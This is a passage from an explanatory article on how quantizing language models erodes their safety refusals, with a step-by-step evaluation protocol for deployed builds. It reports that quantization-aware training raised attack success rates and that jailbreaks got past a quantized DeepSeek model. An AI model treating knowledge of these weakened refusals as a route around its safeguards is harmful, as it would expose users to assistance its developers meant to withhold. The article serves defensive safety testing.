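| Fine-tuned, then rounded to 4 bits | 55.7% | 34.1% |
| ReQAT at 4 bits | 65.6% | 41.9% |

The fair comparison is with the fine-tuned 16-bit model, because fine-tuning alone raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points. ReQAT closed the gap for Qwen but left Llama 7 points behind. The 4-bit Qwen model produced up to 3.1 times as many tokens per second on Nvidia's B200 chip.

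Training that restores a quantized model's reasoning does not necessarily preserve its refusals. ReQAT trains on maths, and its main tests cover maths and programming. In *Q-resafe*'s tests, quantization-aware training on harmless conversations raised Llama-2-7B's attack success rate from 0.3% to 16.9% at 4 bits and 15.1% at 8 bits. The similar results at both precisions suggest that the training did more damage than the rounding. Developers who use quantization-aware training therefore need to repeat the safety tests afterwards, and may need to include refusals in the training data.

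### Models released at low precision

Some developers publish low-precision weights as the standard release. OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models in MXFP4, and Moonshot has released Kimi models in INT4. Users who download these weights may be getting the same version that the developer tested for safety, but the format alone doesn't confirm this, because the developer could have tested a 16-bit version instead.

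Converting MXFP4 weights to 16 bits for use on older chips doesn't change their values, since 16-bit numbers can represent them exactly. Rounding them to a different 4-bit format creates a new, untested build. Even with identical weights, an operator may use a different cache format, serving program or chat template. For example, Kimi K2 at first made few valid tool calls on a vLLM server that was running the published weights.

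Companies tend to report more about capability than about refusal at the precision they deploy. Cloudflare and Nvidia publish benchmark scores for their low-precision models, and Anthropic's postmortem doesn't give the precision it uses for Claude. Companies could close this gap by listing the precision of the weights, activations and cache for each safety result in a system card.

### A test for the deployed build

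An operator with access to the original weights can test a build as follows:

1. Serve the build with the program, chip, chat template, system prompt, cache format and sampling settings that users will get. Serve the original at 16 bits in the same program, and record every setting.
2. Check both versions on ordinary text and a few simple tasks, so that a broken conversion does not pass for a change in refusal.
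3. Choose harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound dangerous, in the languages and at the lengths that users send.
4. Run the same prompts through the original, an 8-bit build and the deployed build. Restart the original and the deployed build and run them again to measure the noise.
5. Label the replies without knowing which version wrote them, and check a sample by hand. Count refusals lost and gained separately for harmful and harmless requests.
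6. Compare each net change with a limit chosen before the test.

Borderline requests are especially useful for testing a quantized build. Kaya, Razan and Shivam (2026) found that 4-bit rounding breaks the refusals that were weakest at full precision. A tester can find such requests by sampling the original model several times, but should then collect fresh replies for the comparison. Otherwise, some requests will be selected because the original happened to refuse them, and the quantized build will look worse by chance.

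Testing with jailbreaks can reveal safety losses that testing with direct requests misses. With a 5-bit cache, DeepSeek-7B kept all its refusals of plainly harmful requests in one of the small test sets used by Xu and colleagues, but complied with 15.4% of the jailbreaks it had refused at 16 bits. That is probably only two prompts out of 13, which is enough reason to include jailbreaks in testing but too small a sample to estimate the risk.

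Suppose the test has N = 870 harmful requests, and the build loses b = 60 refusals and gains c = 34. The refusal rate falls by (b − c)/N, or 3.0 points, with a standard error of

√[b + c − (b − c)²/N] / N ≈ 1.1 points.

The 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.2 points. If the operator's limit is 2 points, the build has not passed, because the test can't rule out a larger loss. The operator can then return the cache to 16 bits while keeping the quantized weights, or the reverse, to see which change caused the loss. The KV-cache diagnostic by Xu and colleagues can help locate a sensitive layer, and Kadadekar's refusal-phrase index can help the operator decide which of several builds to test first.

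None of these studies reports how long the whole procedure takes, but a rough estimate is possible. With 870 harmful and 460 harmless prompts, the five runs produce 6,650 replies. If each reply is 400 tokens long, a server that generates 1,000 tokens per second needs about 45 minutes. For a reasoning model that generates 10,000 tokens per reply, the same server would need more than 18 hours. Labelling the replies takes additional time, and the operator has to repeat at least part of the test after changing the serving program, the chip or the cache format.
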